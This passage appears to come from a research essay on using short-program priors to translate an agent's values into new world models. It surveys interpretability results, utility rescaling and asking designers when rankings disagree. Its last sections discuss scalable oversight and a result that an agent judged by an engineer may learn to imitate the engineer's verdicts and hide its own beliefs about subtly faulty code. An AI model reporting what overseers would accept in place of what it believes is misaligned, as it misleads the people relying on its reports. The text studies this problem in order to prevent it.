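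An agent that averages therefore needs utilities that are bounded and on comparable scales. One method is to rescale each definition so that the worst available outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The dated definition can then contribute no more than about a billionth on U. But rescaling also changes how the two serious candidates compare. Suppose the agent on V can make 100 kilograms of carbon-14 diamond or one kilogram of ordinary diamond. Measured in kilograms, the carbon-14 diamond is worth 11 on average and the ordinary diamond 1. After rescaling, the single kilogram is the best possible outcome under the narrow definition, so its average value is 0.89, against 0.11 for the carbon-14 diamond. This reverses the decision. The locating-cost prior does not determine which scale is right, so the designers have to decide.

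### Guessing which program is shortest

When people estimate program lengths by intuition, all these uses of the prior face the objection that the estimates may not approximate the ideal method. A good approximation usually applies the ideal method on a smaller scale. For example, a doctor who combines a rough estimate of how common a disease is with the error rate of a test is applying Bayes' rule to two hypotheses instead of all possible ones, and better figures would improve the result. By contrast, someone who guesses which bridge rule has the shortest program hasn't searched even a small part of the space of programs. They are guessing the result the ideal method would give, and their guess may have little to do with how that method works.

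The agent might have to find the length of the shortest program that picks out each of ten diamonds in a museum. That program might use the diamond's catalogue number, its mass, its distance from the door or an accident in the order in which the world model lists its atoms. A visitor who knows all these facts still can't tell which diamond has the shortest program, and would probably give each one a 10% chance. This is sensible for someone who doesn't know the prior, but the prior itself might give one diamond a thousand times the weight of another.

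The objection is weaker against a computer that searches for short programs under a time limit, because that search is a reduced version of the ideal one. Its results may still be in the wrong order when time runs out, as in the earlier search for vault and camera programs. A language model that scores the wording of a definition is more like the person who guesses.

Defenders can reply that a rough prior need only exclude gerrymandered bridges, which draw arbitrary boundaries around what counts. They can often exclude these by counting programs, without finding the shortest program for any bridge. There are over a million hours at which a dated definition could switch to graphite, but only about a thousand programs shorter than ten bits. On any machine, at least 99.9% of the hours therefore take ten bits or more to specify. Defenders don't have to guess what the ideal prior would assign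 to most dated definitions, because the counting argument uses the same facts about programs that determine the prior.

This reply supports using the prior to screen bridge rules, but not to select the one with the shortest description. Counting shows that most hours need long descriptions, but a particular hour, such as midnight at the turn of a century, may have a short one. Counting also doesn't show whether "six protons" is shorter than a rival definition that chemists find equally natural. The prior adds little when people choose the candidates themselves, because they would already reject a definition of diamond that switches to graphite at a random hour. It is more useful when a computer generates thousands of candidates and nobody has time to read them all.

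### Evidence from interpreting neural networks

The experiments closest to a test of the prior come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers propose an algorithm that a network might use, then look for an alignment map, which converts the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables. An alignment map resembles a value bridge because it specifies which parts of a learned model correspond to a concept people already have. To test the map, researchers run the network on one input, replace the activity mapped to one variable with the corresponding activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

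Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these maps can be as complex as one likes, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task it solves. One assumption is that no layer of the network loses information about the input. A map of unlimited complexity can then recover the input from the activity and run the algorithm itself. The same problem arose with Cai, who could explain anything with an apricot and a sufficiently elaborate bridge.

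The experiments show that a computer can find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that two friends found a mango and that one gave it to the other, and has to name the friend who received it. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Using an eight-layer network as the map, they matched the proposed algorithm almost perfectly to the largest model at every stage of training, and even before training, when its parameters were random. The model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Much simpler linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

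These results are good evidence that a bridge needs some penalty for complexity. They also suggest that we can learn something about a model from a simple bridge that works, since linear maps did not find the algorithm in a network that had learned nothing. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. A description length would set the trade-off, though it would depend on the reference machine. Their experiments also don't show that the simplest successful map picks out the concept people intended.

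Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then enumerated the explanations that fit it. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part, or about 45,500 in total. In larger networks, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. There may be several maps even between a fixed network and a fixed algorithm, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes.

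According to Méloux and colleagues, simplicity or sparsity "cannot single out one explanation" in their experiments. They ask whether one should dismiss an explanation because it uses one more node than its rival. Measuring description lengths in bits, which they didn't do, would break many of the ties left by counting parts. But picking out one of 45,500 candidates takes about 15.5 bits of information, and if the best few differ by only a bit or two, most of that information will come from the choice of machine. The networks were also very small. Training one on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, so networks with more demanding tasks may have fewer explanations.

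Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, explain why compression alone might favour the wrong concepts. They divide the length of an explanation into the bits needed to describe the network's parts and connections and the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. A compression that saves 100 bits on describing the parts but adds 120 bits to relating them to human concepts makes the explanation worse. They prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that are easier for people to interpret. They note that compression has often produced interpretable results in practice, but their guarantee holds only if the designers already know enough about human concepts to build them into the code.

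### When to trust a ranking and when to ask

An agent could apply the safety condition for a change of machine and act on a ranking only when the cost gap is larger than the sum of the two translation constants. This use of the condition is an extrapolation from the invariance theorem, not a published proposal for translating values. It would prevent the agent from choosing between the broad and narrow definitions because of a difference of three or four bits. But it would also prevent the agent from rejecting the dated definition, since the thresholds for real programming languages are likely to be hundreds of bits or more. The condition also concerns true costs, and a search that gives only upper bounds can't confirm that a gap is real.

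A less strict rule, also an extrapolation, would require several machines to agree. On both U and V, the dated definition takes at least 22 more bits than either rival, so the agent would discard it and leave the choice between the other two open. This rule is more practical because it doesn't need the translation constants. However, agreement among ten programming languages is weaker evidence than it looks if people with similar habits designed them all. Müller's renaming argument applies here too, since some other group of machines will agree on the opposite ranking. If the rule requires unanimity, one rigged machine on the list can block every decision.

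When machines disagree, the agent can ask a person. This fits the view that the choice of machine is part of one's values, since on that view only the designers can say which machine is right. A similar idea appears in the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post about universal priors that give weight to hypotheses in which someone manipulates the predictions. One commenter wanted to ensure that the correct hypothesis has weight comparable to the harmful ones, and then have the agent act cautiously wherever the heavily weighted hypotheses disagree. Another compared this to "KWIK" learning, in which a learner declines to answer when it is uncertain. A prior used in this way only has to give the right bridge rule substantial weight, which is much easier than giving it the most weight.

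A few answers from the designers can outweigh a small gap. Suppose they want the narrow definition, and each answer they give is nine times as probable if the narrow definition is right as if the broad one is. Three independent answers multiply the odds by 729. On U, the odds change from 16 to 1 against the narrow definition to about 46 to 1 in its favour, and on V they rise from 8 to 1 in its favour to more than 5,800 to 1. Both versions of the agent then choose to make 50 kilograms of ordinary diamond over 100 kilograms of carbon-14 diamond. This works only if the answers are about cases where the definitions differ and the designers understand those cases.

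*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives a condition under which such cases are enough. If the translation between the two ontologies is linear, and people correctly understand some of the possible histories, the ambiguity disappears when those histories are varied enough to cover all the relevant combinations of features. One history in which people know that a thief has tampered with the camera would break the tie between the vault and the camera. A model with a thousand independent features might need a thousand suitably different histories, and people may find the most important ones hardest to judge.

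*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback can fail even if every answer during training is correct. In one example, an agent learns to say whether code works, with a human engineer as the judge. The agent may learn to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers on code that the engineer can judge, but differ on code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss. A training method that selects agents only by their performance in training may therefore produce one that imitates the engineer.

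A preference for short programs is not indifference, so the theorem doesn't rule it out as a remedy. But it helps only if the honest agent is the shorter one. Suppose translating the agent's beliefs into the engineer's terms takes 800 bits and modelling the engineer's judgement takes 500. All else being equal, the prior then favours imitation by 300 bits. Friedl and colleagues also show that if the judge makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent imitates the judge, so no preference among such agents can produce an honest one. Both results assume that the agent and its developers already describe the world with the same variables. An agent with a new world model would also have to work out what the engineer's questions refer to, which requires a bridge rule.
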